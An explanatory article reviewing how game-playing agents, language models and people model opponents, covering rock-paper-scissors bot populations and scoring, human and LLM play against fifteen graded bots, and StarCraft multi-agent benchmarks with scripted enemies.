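With three moves, the second-guessing repeats after three steps, so further layers add nothing. The six replies include each move twice, so on their own they don't favour any move. The program checks how each of the six rules would have done in the rounds already played and follows the most successful one. Against Freqbot2, for example, the fourth rule wins. If Iocaine Powder has mostly played rock, a frequency count of its own moves forecasts rock, Freqbot2 plays paper to beat it, and scissors beats the paper.

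The program uses three types of predictor. The first assumes that a player will repeat its most common move. The second looks for earlier points in the record that match the last few rounds and predicts the move that usually came next. The program runs this predictor with six different lengths of history. The third guesses at random. Random guessing gains nothing on average, so the program uses it only when everything else has been losing, as a defence against stronger opponents.

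All of this assumes that rules that did well in past rounds will do well in the next, which fails if the opponent changes its behaviour. Iocaine Powder therefore also compares several spans of history, such as the last 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds, and scores its rules over whichever span has worked best. Greenberg has the same general design with more predictors and better history matching. Its code is public but undocumented, and Bédard-Couture and Kharma found its improvements hard to identify.

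### Three scores

Write G(π, b) for the points that agent π earns on average in a 1,000-round match against bot b. Lanctot and colleagues calculate:

population return(π) = average over b of G(π, b)

within-population exploitability(π) = max over b of G(b, π)

aggregate score(π) = population return(π) − within-population exploitability(π)

Within-population exploitability is how much the agent loses to whichever of the 43 bots does best against it. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, this is the agent's worst result with the sign reversed. The aggregate score is therefore the agent's average result plus its worst result.

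| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Biopic | 196.36 | 36.66 | 159.70 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Best regret-minimising agent | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Random bot | 0.23 | 1.20 | −0.96 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.33 | 529.75 | −357.42 |
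| Always-rock bot | −610.12 | 1000.00 | −1610.12 |

PopRL, Chinchilla and the regret-minimising agent are learning systems that Lanctot and colleagues tested in 2023. The rest are among the 43 bots.

Subtracting exploitability can change the ranking a great deal. RussRocker4 came fourth in the 1999 competition and has the eighth-highest population return of the 43 bots, but one opponent beats it by 530 points. By aggregate score it falls to 29th, while the random bot rises from 27th to 17th. The right order depends on how much a heavy loss to a single opponent should count. Lanctot and colleagues weight population return and exploitability equally and suggest that other uses may call for other weights.

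Greenberg leads Iocaine Powder almost entirely because it beats the other programs by larger margins. No bot, including Greenberg, beats Iocaine Powder by more than about 5 points in 1,000 rounds, a margin that would have counted as a tie in Billings's second ranking.

Agents that play fixed moves also score poorly. Lanctot and colleagues tested agents that played only rock, only paper or only scissors, and all three lost more than 600 points per match because most of the bots soon detect the pattern. The bot that plays a fixed sequence based on the digits of pi averages 4.5. Someone with the bots' code could probably design a better fixed sequence, but a population return above 100 is good evidence that an agent is responding to its opponent.

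### The learning agents of 2023

Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022, did surprisingly well for a system with no training on the game. Lanctot and colleagues gave the model the moves so far and a short instruction to guess the next one. They then always played the move that beats whichever of the letters R, P and S the model rated most likely. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, would have ranked fourth among the bots by aggregate score.

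Most of its points came from very weak opponents. Six of the 43 bots, including always-rock, the rotating bot and Copybot, each lost to it by more than 840 points and together accounted for two thirds of its population return. Its average result against 15 of the bots was a loss, though never by more than 46 points.

Larger models did better, but the final improvement, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, came mostly from becoming harder to exploit. Population return rose only from 198.6 to 201.0, while exploitability fell from 165.4 to 45.8, raising the aggregate score from 33.2 to 155.2. The smaller model already beat the weak bots about as thoroughly as the larger one did, but the strong bots could predict its moves.

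The regret-minimising agents use methods from online learning. The simplest keeps its external regret low by shifting towards the moves that would have earned more so far, but it can't exploit the rotating bot. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave the agents six more options, such as repeating the opponent's last move or playing the move that would have beaten it. The best agent chose among all of these with a method that aims to do well over every stretch of the match, and scored 148.51.

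They also tried giving these agents a separate learner for each recent history. With no history, the same method had a population return of 67 and an exploitability of 35. Remembering one round raised these to 178 and 91. Remembering two rounds lowered the return slightly to 171 and raised exploitability to 155. Two rounds can go in 81 ways, so each learner sees on average only about 12 rounds per match, which is probably too few to learn much reliably.

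Standard reinforcement learners did no better than random play. Lanctot and colleagues trained each learner against a separate copy of itself, with its own network or table, so the learners never played a weak bot during training. They report a best aggregate score of 8.10, for Q-learning with a memory of ten rounds, but this appears to be a mistake, because the population return of −0.52 minus the exploitability of 8.62 is −9.14. The next best scores are 7.60 and 7.13, so the conclusion is the same.

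The Q-learning agent's ten-round memory helps explain the result. Ten rounds can go in about 3.5 billion ways, and the agent keeps a separate estimate for each. It trained on at most a billion rounds (a million matches of 1,000 rounds), so it can't have visited most of these situations, and it probably played close to random because it had learned so little. With a memory of one round, it had plenty of data for each situation and lost 531 points per match.

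Small differences in exploitability near zero mean little. A perfectly random player has no exploitability, but it scored 9.31 in the learners' evaluation because taking the worst of 43 noisy averages always produces a positive number. The size of that number depends on how many matches go into each average. In the bots' own evaluation, with 1,000 matches per pairing, the random bot scored only 1.20. Some of the gap between PopRL and Iocaine Powder could have the same cause.

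### Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

One agent in the study was trained to approach a Nash equilibrium using regularised Nash dynamics, the algorithm behind DeepMind's Stratego program. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the rewards to draw play towards the equilibrium. The agent lost between 5 and 10 points per match on average and at most 40 to any bot.

This is close to the result of uniformly random play, which averages 0 against every opponent. In poker, an equilibrium player profits when its opponent blunders by folding an excellent hand. Rock-paper-scissors has no such blunders, so a player can win on average only by deviating from the equilibrium, and some opponent can exploit any deviation.

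Contestants understood this in 1999. In the thread that Billings started, Lee Daniel Crocker described a program that plays an obvious pattern until its opponent starts to exploit it, and then plays whatever beats the exploiting move. Jason Hutchens, whose program came third, objected that the points lost as bait would always exceed the points won after the switch, because a good predictor would notice the change quickly. DesJardins answered that against any opponent that isn't random, some sequence of moves must gain more than it loses. He was right in principle, but Crocker's program still had to find such a sequence while playing an unknown opponent.

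An agent that protects itself gives up possible gains. For example, suppose it estimates that its opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round if the estimate is right, but loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors.

Restricted Nash response is a method for finding compromises between these extremes. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling described it in 2008 in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The agent assumes that with probability w the opponent follows the estimated policy, and that otherwise it is free to play whatever hurts the agent most. The agent then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. In other words, it chooses its policy π to maximise

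w × (earnings against the estimated policy) − (1 − w) × (exploitability of π)

For the opponent above, the answer depends on w as follows:

| Weight w on the estimate | Agent's policy | Earnings per round if the estimate is right | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, no scissors | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

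The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible profit at one third of the maximum risk. An agent that occasionally played paper and otherwise played at random would earn only 0.083 with the same exploitability. The middle policy does better because it drops scissors, the worst move against this opponent, while keeping enough rock to punish an opponent that switches to scissors. A modest shift towards the best response can also carry much less risk than always playing it.

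A stricter approach, safe exploitation, lets an agent exploit its opponent only in ways that keep its expected total at or above what equilibrium play would secure, whatever the opponent does. This allows some exploitation in poker, where an agent can risk what it has already gained from an opponent's blunders. It allows none in rock-paper-scissors, because if the agent ever departs from random play, an opponent that plays randomly until that moment and then takes advantage will beat it on average. A safe agent must therefore play randomly for all 1,000 rounds.

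Several bots limit their losses. Antirotnbot looks for patterns in how its opponent moves from one choice to the next, and if its losses reach 4%, it plays randomly from then on. It has a population return of 121, and no bot beats it by more than 59 points. Iocaine Powder's random predictor has a similar effect. This protection works well in a long match, where losing a few dozen points before giving up on prediction matters little, but it would be much less useful in a match of 20 rounds.

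The problem also arises in games too complex to solve. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, studied simulated robots in which one agent controls part of the body and tries to move forward while another controls the rest and tries to move backward. Their agent forms its opponent model by combining the moves it has seen with a prior assumption that the opponent plays close to equilibrium:

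probability of a policy given the data ∝ prior probability of the policy × probability of the data under the policy

The agent plays cautiously when it has little data, because the prior dominates, and adapts more as evidence accumulates. The researchers couldn't compute the equilibrium, so they approximated the prior with five policies trained against varied opponents. They then let the agent adapt to one opponent while a second opponent trained to exploit it. The agent did better against the first opponent and remained hard for the second to exploit.

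### How PopRL trains

PopRL, short for population reinforcement learning, was the strongest learning agent in the 2023 study. Lanctot and colleagues cite restricted Nash response as an inspiration for it. PopRL uses IMPALA, a 2018 reinforcement learning algorithm, with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from round to round. The agent can use that memory to store what it has learned about its current opponent.

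Two copies of the agent train at the same time, each with its own network. For each copy, training repeats these steps:

1. With probability p, choose the other copy as the opponent. Otherwise, choose one of the 43 bots, all with equal probability.
2. Label the match with the opponent's identity, a number from 0 to 42 for the bots and 43 for the other copy.
3. Play 1,000 rounds. The agent sees the moves but not the label.
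4. Have the network guess the label as well as choose its moves.
5. After a batch of matches, adjust the network to reduce (1 − ρ) × (reinforcement learning loss) + ρ × (identification loss).

The first part of the combined loss rewards winning, the second penalises wrong guesses about the opponent's identity, and ρ sets the balance between them. Identifying the opponent earns no points in the game, but it probably helps the network learn what to remember. The result of one round is weak evidence of whether the network is tracking the right features of its opponent, whereas the opponent's identity label provides a correct answer for every match.

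The agent learns to exploit weaknesses by playing the bots, and the other copy is there to punish it for becoming predictable. In terms of restricted Nash response, the bots stand in for the estimated policy and the other copy for the free opponent. But the copy is a weaker adversary than the free opponent in the theory, because it is also learning to beat the 43 bots and isn't trained solely to exploit this agent's worst weakness.

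With the best settings, PopRL's population return was 258, slightly higher than Iocaine Powder's 255, but its aggregate score was 3 points lower. Greenberg was well ahead of both. However, PopRL had trained on the same 43 bots that Lanctot and colleagues used to score it, with the bots' identities as training labels, whereas Egnor wrote Iocaine Powder without seeing most of its opponents. PopRL's score therefore measures how well it recognises and beats familiar bots, and probably overstates how well it would do against unfamiliar ones.

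### Bots the agent has not met

Lanctot and colleagues measured that difference with a simpler agent that used IMPALA and trained only against bots. When it trained on all 43, its population return reached about 220. They then trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten. Its return fell to between 120 and 130, averaged over 50 different choices of the ten.

A little over half of the agent's winnings therefore carried over to unfamiliar bots. That is far more than the zero a random player would earn, so the agent had learned something general about how such programs behave. But many of the 43 bots resemble one another, and a held-out bot is often very similar to one of the 33 training bots. A population with fewer near-duplicates would probably have been harder. Adding the identification task raised the return on held-out bots by 11 to 16 points, even though none of the labels referred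 to those bots.

In a separate experiment that tested only prediction, Lanctot and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of 30 bots as they played one another, then tested it on matches among the remaining 13. Its accuracy was 69.1% on the familiar bots and 55.7% on the others, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of the drop came from predicting an unfamiliar bot, since accuracy was still 67.4% when only the bot's opponent was new.

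Those accuracies would produce high scores if they carried over to play. A player that counters every forecast wins when the forecast is correct and ties or loses when it is wrong. If those ties and losses are equally common, an accuracy of a earns a − (1 − a)/2 points per round, so 55.7% would earn about 335 points per match, more than Greenberg averages. But the network was forecasting games it did not play in. Once an agent acts on its forecasts, the stronger bots respond to its moves, and the patterns it has found may disappear.

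### What the 43 bots can miss

Within-population exploitability counts only weaknesses that one of the 43 bots attacks. To measure what this misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight reinforcement learners separately against each bot and recorded the best result. The trained exploiters won an average of 420.3 points per match, compared with 316.1 for the most successful bot in the population. The bots therefore found about 75% as much exploitability as the trained exploiters. Lanctot and colleagues considered this consistent enough to use the within-population measure, which takes less computation, for everything else.

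Even the trained exploiters give only a lower limit on how much a program can be exploited, since a better learner might win more. Greenberg's score of 3.65 is evidence only that no program in this collection can beat it by much. Anyone with a copy of Greenberg's code could run it alongside the match and predict every move that didn't depend on hidden random numbers. Iocaine Powder does nothing to disguise its play, and Bozsolik expects that a program written specifically to beat it would succeed.

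Lanctot and colleagues also limit their claims to repeated rock-paper-scissors. Another game would need its own bots and perhaps other metrics, and they do not offer the scores as a general ranking of learning algorithms. They suggest testing agents on the larger collection from RPS Contest, or on a population that gains and loses members over time.

Their results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what learning systems can do. Chinchilla is a 2022 model that was given one plain prompt, and researchers have since tested newer models, along with people, on a smaller set of 15 bots. The full set of 43 is still in use. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models write complete policies as program code and evaluates them against the 43 bots with the same three scores. As in the original competitions, each entry is a program that people can read. This approach also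 makes it harder to treat the bots as unknown opponents, because Iocaine Powder's code has been public since around 2000, and a language model may well have been trained on it and on published advice about how to beat it.

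## People and language models against the same fifteen bots

The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs differ in many ways, so a score against them shows little about which patterns an agent can detect. The psychologists Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul wrote 15 simpler bots for the same game and graded them by how much a player must track to predict each one. Their paper *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) reports how people played against these bots. Researchers have since had four language models play the same games.

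### The experiment with people

Each of the 411 participants played 300 rounds against a single bot. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Brockbank and Vul chose these scores to keep people interested, since someone who wins and loses equally often still gains points. A random player averages (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0.67 points per round, or 200 over the match, so a positive score is not evidence of skill. Win rates are easier to interpret because random play wins a third of the rounds against any bot.

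In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021), Brockbank and Vul pointed out that most studies of people playing this game used opponents that moved at random or that changed from round to round. Neither kind gives a player a pattern to find. They also argued that the game is a purer test of adapting to one opponent than chess, where a strong player beats most opponents without studying them.

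Brockbank and Vul call seven of their bots non-adaptive, because each follows a set pattern. The other eight are adaptive: they record the player's moves, predict the next one and play to beat it. All 15 count as fixed-policy bots, since even the adaptive ones use the same learning procedure in every match.

### Seven bots that follow a pattern

The patterns consist of shifts from one move to another. A player shifts up by choosing the move that beats an earlier one (rock to paper, paper to scissors or scissors to rock), shifts down by choosing the move that loses to it, and stays by repeating it. Each non-adaptive bot follows its rule 90% of the time, so a player who knows the rule can win about 90% of rounds.

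Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, give the win rates of the 218 people who faced these seven bots:

| Bots | Rule | What a player must track | People's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Shift up (bot 1) or down (bot 2) from its own last move | The bot's last move | 57.9% to 66.5% |
| 3 and 4 | Shift up from the player's last move (bot 3) or copy it (bot 4) | The player's own last move | 57.9% to 66.5% |
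| 5 | Stay after a win, shift up after a loss, shift down after a tie | The bot's last move and the result | About 40% |
| 6 | Shift up after a win, shift down after a loss, stay after a tie | The bot's last move and the result | About 40% |
| 7 | A different shift for each combination of the last result and its own previous shift | The bot's last two moves and the result | 34.1% |

Bot 5, for example, chooses each move based on its previous move and the result of that round. Suppose it has just played rock. If rock lost, the bot shifts up to paper, and the player should choose scissors. If rock won, the bot plays rock again, and the player should choose paper. If the round was a tie, the bot shifts down to scissors, and the player should choose rock.

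Someone who discovers only part of this rule gains nothing in the long run. Suppose a player notices that bot 5 often shifts up and assumes it always will. After the bot plays rock, this player expects paper and chooses scissors. If the bot lost the last round, it does play paper and loses again. But if it won, it repeats rock and wins again, and if it tied, it plays scissors and ties again. Each result therefore repeats until the bot breaks its rule, which happens once in ten rounds on average. The player sees long streaks of wins, losses and ties, and wins a third of all rounds if the bot's exceptions split evenly between the other two moves. A real player would probably drop the theory during a losing streak, even if it had worked a few rounds earlier.

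People quickly learned to beat bots 1 to 4. They did much worse against bots 5 and 6, winning 41.3% of rounds against one and 39.7% against the other, and most of their improvement against these two came in roughly the last 100 rounds. They never did better than chance against bot 7.

These results suggest that people can detect shifts and perhaps some dependence on results, but nothing more complicated. *Model Results*, a page on Brockbank's project site, describes simulated players that each count one kind of pattern in the bot's moves and choose a reply based on those counts. A simulated player that counted only how often the bot played each move stayed at chance against all seven bots, so any real success requires noticing some kind of sequence. One that counted only simple shifts, ignoring results, had some success against bots 5 and 6, because those bots happened to make some shifts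 more often than others. People's win rates of about 40% against these two bots could have come from the same simple counting. A simulated player that did take results into account far outperformed people against both bots.

Bot 7 is difficult in another way, because its rule has nine cases and a player has to meet each one several times to learn it. The simulated player that tracked all nine eventually beat bot 7, but it needed more rounds than against the simpler bots. When Cross and colleagues gave an agent built on the language model GPT-4o a written description of its opponent's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against each of the other six bots but still did poorly against bot 7, whose description was 352 words long. At least this agent, then, failed against bots 5 and 6 because it had not found their rules, but it was also unable to apply bot 7's rule.

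### What a rising win rate adds

A high win rate can come from habit. A person who always plays rock, paper and scissors in that order, without looking at the opponent, wins about 90% of rounds against bot 4. That bot copies the player's last move, so when the person moves from rock to paper, the bot usually plays rock and loses. Against bot 3, the same habit mostly produces ties. Against bots 1, 2, 5 and 6, any sequence of moves fixed in advance wins only a third of the time on average.

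The change in a player's win rate during the match helps to separate habit from learning. A person who already has the right habit wins at the full rate from the second round, while a person who has to find the pattern starts by winning about a third of rounds and improves as evidence builds. The people in the experiment improved in this way against the simple bots, which is better evidence of online adaptation than their average win rate. It still doesn't show that they had an opponent model, since someone could discover by trial and error that playing the three moves in order beats bot 4.

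When Cross and colleagues had GPT-4o choose moves without first writing out any reasoning, it scored at or below chance against every non-adaptive bot except bot 4. More elaborate versions, which reasoned about the opponent, did worse against bot 4 than this plain one did. A mild tendency to name the moves in their usual order would be enough to produce this pattern and may explain it.

### Eight bots that predict the player

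The simplest adaptive bot counts how often the player shifts up, shifts down or stays. Suppose a player has shifted up 12 times, stayed 8 times and shifted down 5 times, and has just played rock. The bot predicts another shift up, to paper, and plays scissors. A player who understands this can win by playing rock again.

The trick soon stops working because the bot counts each time the player stays. After four such wins, the counts for staying and shifting up are both 12, so the bot predicts one or the other at random. Once the count for staying is higher, the bot predicts rock and plays paper, so the player has to shift down to scissors. An adaptive bot always plays the move that beats its prediction, so anyone who keeps the same counts can win almost every round.

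The bots differ in how detailed their records are. An earlier report on this part of the experiment, *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021), grades them by the number of counts each one keeps. Two bots keep 3 counts each. Three keep 9, such as one for each shift after each possible result. The last three keep 27, such as one for each move after every possible pair of the player's previous two moves.

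People's results followed this grading closely. Most people beat the two simplest bots, with 17 of 21 finishing ahead of one and 22 of 26 ahead of the other. On average, people beat one of the bots with 9 counts and came out about even with the other two. All three bots with 27 counts beat people on average. Only 4 of 20 people broke even or better against one of the two hardest bots, and only 4 of 26 did so against the other.

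A player who wins at the chance rate of 33% against bots 1 to 7, which don't adapt, has missed an opportunity to exploit them. The adaptive bots exploit every regularity they can count, so a player who wins 33% against them has at least avoided being predictable, but people often failed to do this. Brockbank and Vul found a correlation of 0.958 between how strongly a pattern appeared in data from people playing one another and how much the matching bot won by exploiting it. People seem to keep the same habits even when an opponent exploits them.

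### Four language models in the same games

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and with OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each of the 15 bots, or 90,000 moves in total. In every round, the researchers sent the model the rules and all earlier moves and results, and asked for its next move. The models could reason before answering, but their reasoning did not carry over between rounds, so a model that had inferred the bot's rule in one round had to infer it again from the record in the next.

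The three stronger models won more often than people. Their advantage was largest against bots 5 and 6, where a player has to connect the bot's shift with the result of the last round. GPT OSS 120B performed close to chance against those two bots. People and all four models were near chance against bot 7.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 reached a high win rate much sooner than people did, but once people had learned a pattern, they won at a similar rate. Much of the gap in average win rates therefore comes from the early rounds, when the models had already found the pattern and people were still looking for it. The models' lead would probably have been larger in a match of 30 rounds, and in a match of 3,000 it might have nearly disappeared against the bots that people can eventually work out.

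GPT OSS 120B got worse as its matches went on. The non-adaptive bots follow the same rules in round 300 as in round 30, so the decline must come from the model. Wang and colleagues suspect the model cannot make good use of a long record. If so, giving it only the last 20 or 30 rounds, which are enough to learn any of the simple rules, might improve its play.

Every player won less often against the adaptive bots. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the time against the two hardest, which means these bots successfully predicted their moves. The three stronger models won slightly more than a third of the time. They did better than people, but this is weak evidence that they understood the bots, because random play would have done almost as well.

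These results are very different from those of a few years earlier. Wang and colleagues report that in a 10-round version published by Fan and colleagues in 2024, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, while GPT-4 could do some basic opponent modelling but was still worse than people. Ten rounds leave little time to learn, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But GPT-4o also did badly over 300 rounds when it answered without reasoning, which suggests that match length was not the whole problem. The newer results are a year old, since the researchers collected them in November and December 2025.

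### Programs that imitate the players

Wang and colleagues also wanted to know how the players chose their moves. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Here the task was to predict a player's next move from the match so far. The search worked as follows:

1. Start with a program that gives each move a probability of one third.
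2. Have Gemini 2.5 Flash propose changes to the code.
3. Fit the new program's adjustable numbers, of which it may have at most ten, to half of the recorded matches.
4. Score the program on how well it predicts and how simple its code is, and use the best programs as the basis for further changes.

The researchers ran this search separately for people and for each model, and tested the programs on the other half of the matches. For each player, they picked the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best. The score is roughly the probability that the program assigned to the moves the player made, so random guessing scores 0.333.

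All five chosen programs have the same two parts. One is a table of values that records how well each move has worked. In most of the programs, the table has a separate entry for each combination of the two players' last moves. The other is an opponent model, which counts the bot's moves and predicts the next one.

| Player | Entries in the value table | Counts in the opponent model | Learns about moves it did not play |
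|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |

An opponent model with 3 counts records only how often the bot plays each move. One with 9 counts records what the bot tends to play after each of its own moves, which is enough to detect that bot 1 goes from rock to paper. One with 27 counts does the same for the bot's last two moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models probably win more because they keep a more complex model of the opponent than people do.

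The programs are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. People won about 60% of rounds against bots that nobody can beat by counting moves, so those wins must come from the human program's value table rather than its 3 counts. In principle, a table based on both players' last moves is enough to beat bots 1 to 6, because those bots' next moves depend on nothing else. The human program is the only one that learns nothing about the moves it didn't play. When a person plays rock and loses to paper, the program lowers its value for rock, while the Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs also record that scissors would have won. Learning from every alternative in each round could explain much of the models' faster start, whatever the size of their opponent models.

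Bot 7's rule requires combining its last two moves with the last result. None of the programs does this, which is consistent with the near-random results against bot 7.

The exact sizes in the table also deserve little weight. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, reports how well each program predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves. Gemini's own program, with 9 counts in its opponent model, scored 0.507, and GPT 5.1's, with 27, scored 0.506. The human program scored 0.476 and GPT OSS 120B's scored 0.403. The data clearly distinguish Gemini 2.5 Pro from a person but hardly distinguish 9 counts from 27.

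Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, supported by their predictive accuracy, and not as descriptions of what happens inside a person or a model. Two very different procedures can lead to the same moves. The search was also biased from the start because Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to act as an expert in behavioural game theory, where value learning and opponent modelling are standard ideas, so finding both in the results is unsurprising. The researchers suggest looking for the same mechanisms in the models' internal activity, which would be a much more direct test.

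### How closely the conditions matched

People and models did not play under exactly the same conditions. According to Wang and colleagues, people knew that the bots' strategies were fixed, but not what they were. Brockbank and Vul write that the people who faced adaptive bots were told nothing about their opponent's strategy. The models' instructions didn't mention that the strategies were fixed, but did tell them to consider the opponent's strategy. These differences could affect the results, because the non-adaptive bots break their rules in one round out of ten. A player who knows that the rule never changes has good reason to ignore an occasional surprise, while one who doesn't know this may give up a correct theory.

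A bigger difference is that the models received a full written record of the match in every round. People saw the result of each round and then had to remember it, and those who played the adaptive bots had ten seconds to choose a move. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from memory. Showing people the same record and giving them more time would help to settle this. Cross and colleagues expect that many people would do well against bot 7 if they had more time, outside tools and stronger motivation and were told the rule, and perhaps even if they weren't told it.

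The human results are also averages over many different people. An average win rate of 60% could mean that everyone half-learned the pattern, or that about half the people won 85% of their rounds and the rest played at chance. The researchers also fitted the human program to everyone's matches together, so if some people tracked the bot's shifts and others tracked results, the program could easily look simpler than any one person's strategy. A model's 20 matches against each bot, by contrast, all came from one player. Wang and colleagues think expert players would probably show more sophisticated opponent modelling than the average person, but nobody has tested experts on these bots.

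The study also covers only one game. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the models' progress in predicting opponents may reflect a broader improvement in reasoning about other minds. Rock-paper-scissors is unusually forgiving for a player learning about an opponent. A player who guesses wrong loses at most a point and misses a win, and none of the 15 bots punishes the mistake for the rest of the match, the way grim trigger punishes a defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

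## StarCraft combat against one script and against several

A battle game requires more than predicting the opponent, which is the only skill in rock-paper-scissors. An agent first has to learn to fight, which can take millions of steps of practice. It often practises against the same scripted enemy it is later tested against. For several years, the most popular benchmark for teams of learning agents had only one such enemy per scenario.

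### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which players build armies and fight battles. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, introduced SMAC, a benchmark that keeps only the battles. Its 14 scenarios have preset armies, such as three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight at close range. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side. Each agent sees only what is within a fixed distance of its unit, and can move, stop or attack an enemy in range. The agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory. The learning algorithm can use information about the whole map during training, but during testing each agent has only its own observations and past actions. The score is the share of battles won, with timeouts counted as losses.

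Samvelyan and colleagues chose cooperative problems partly to avoid having to choose which opponents to test against. The agents on a team share a goal, but they still learn whatever works against the enemy army they face. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that StarCraft II's built-in AI controlled this army using carefully handcrafted rules.

### One order in the map file

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) built *SMAClite*, a free imitation of SMAC that runs without the commercial game, so they needed to know exactly how the enemy behaved. Its behaviour looked too simple for an AI supposedly set to "very difficult". To check, they had the agents act at random in three scenarios, using the same random seed each time, and varied the AI's difficulty level. The enemy units behaved identically at every level, and the agents' rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. The results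 were also the same when they removed the AI player from the game altogether.

The enemy units follow a single order in the map file, which is to march towards a point, usually where the agents start, attack any units they meet on the way, and guard the point once they arrive. The game's automatic targeting selects which agent each unit attacks, so the enemy reacts to what the agents do, but the agents face the same bot in every battle.

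In *SMAC-Hard*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe the same order and a weakness in it. Enemy units that reach their destination without noticing any agents can get stuck there, so a team can hide at the start and then attack them one at a time. Many trained teams win this way in one of the hardest scenarios, where they are outnumbered nine to eight.

### What a high win rate shows

A team that wins most of its SMAC battles has learned to coordinate well enough to beat this scripted enemy. That usually takes skills such as focus fire, where several units attack the same enemy until it dies, and kiting, where a unit retreats from a short-range enemy that is chasing it and shoots whenever it is far enough ahead. But after practicing against one script for millions of steps, the agents have nothing left to learn about it during the test, so they can win without an opponent model and would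 have no use for one.

In many StarCraft scenarios, agents hardly need to observe the enemy. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) used MAPPO and QMIX, two standard methods for training teams, to train agents that knew only which unit they controlled and how much time had passed. These agents could do little more than replay a memorised sequence of actions. With MAPPO, they still did as well as normal agents in at least four scenarios. In all but four scenarios, at least one of the two methods produced a good policy without vision.

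Where a memorised sequence wins nearly every battle, even a perfect score is no evidence that a team responds to its opponent.

### What SMACv2 randomised

Ellis and colleagues designed a new version, SMACv2, so that memorised sequences would fail. It draws each side's units at random from three types at the start of every battle. It also randomises their positions, either mirroring the two armies or surrounding the agents with enemies, and replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with values closer to those in the real game. Agents without vision failed to learn a good policy in any of the new scenarios.

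Agents in SMACv2 face a new situation in every battle, but the enemy still follows the same rule. A good score therefore shows that the agents use what they see, but not whether they would notice if the enemy started to behave differently. Researchers still use both SMAC and SMACv2 as standard tests, for example in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

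### Several scripts in SMAC-HARD

Deng and colleagues built SMAC-HARD to vary the enemy's rule. They disabled the attack order in the map files and let Python scripts control the enemy army. Language models write these scripts in a loop:

1. A planner receives a description of the map, the units and the task, and proposes a strategy for each side.
2. Coding models turn each strategy into a decision tree, a program that chooses actions through a series of if-then tests.
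3. The two programs fight each other.
4. A critic studies the results and suggests improvements to the planner and the coders.

Once the win rates settle, Deng and colleagues keep the enemy's program as a test opponent. The environment picks one of the available scripts at random, with equal probabilities unless the user changes them. Users can add their own scripts or let a second learning team control the enemy for self-play.

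In a preliminary experiment by Deng and colleagues, ten marines fought eleven enemy marines that followed one of two scripts. One script attacks the nearest marine, so a wounded marine should step back and let a healthier one take the fire. The other attacks the weakest marine, so a wounded marine should move forward and draw fire while the rest of the team attacks. After two million training steps against either script alone, QMIX and MAPPO won all or nearly all battles. When the enemy's script was chosen at random, QMIX won 36.9% of battles and MAPPO won 39.4%.

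Difficulty telling the scripts apart can't fully explain this drop. A team that always used its response to the first script would win nearly all of its battles against that script, or about half of the total, even if it lost every battle against the other. The trained teams did worse than this policy, which doesn't require identifying the script, so at least some of the drop must come from the difficulty of learning when the two scripts reward opposite moves. More training seems to help. On the same map in the full benchmark, QMIX won 36% of battles after two million steps and 68% after ten million.

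Averaging the results that Deng and colleagues give for 23 scenarios shows how much the two methods lost:

| Trained against | Tested against | Training steps | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | Original order | 2 million | 78% | 76% |
| Mixed scripts | Mixed scripts | 2 million | 38% | 42% |
| Mixed scripts | Mixed scripts | 10 million | 58% | 57% |
| Original order | Mixed scripts | 10 million | 12% | 11% |

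Deng and colleagues report that nearly all methods approach a 100% win rate against the original order within ten million steps, so the win rates of QMIX and MAPPO are roughly 40 points lower against the mixed scripts, even after long training.

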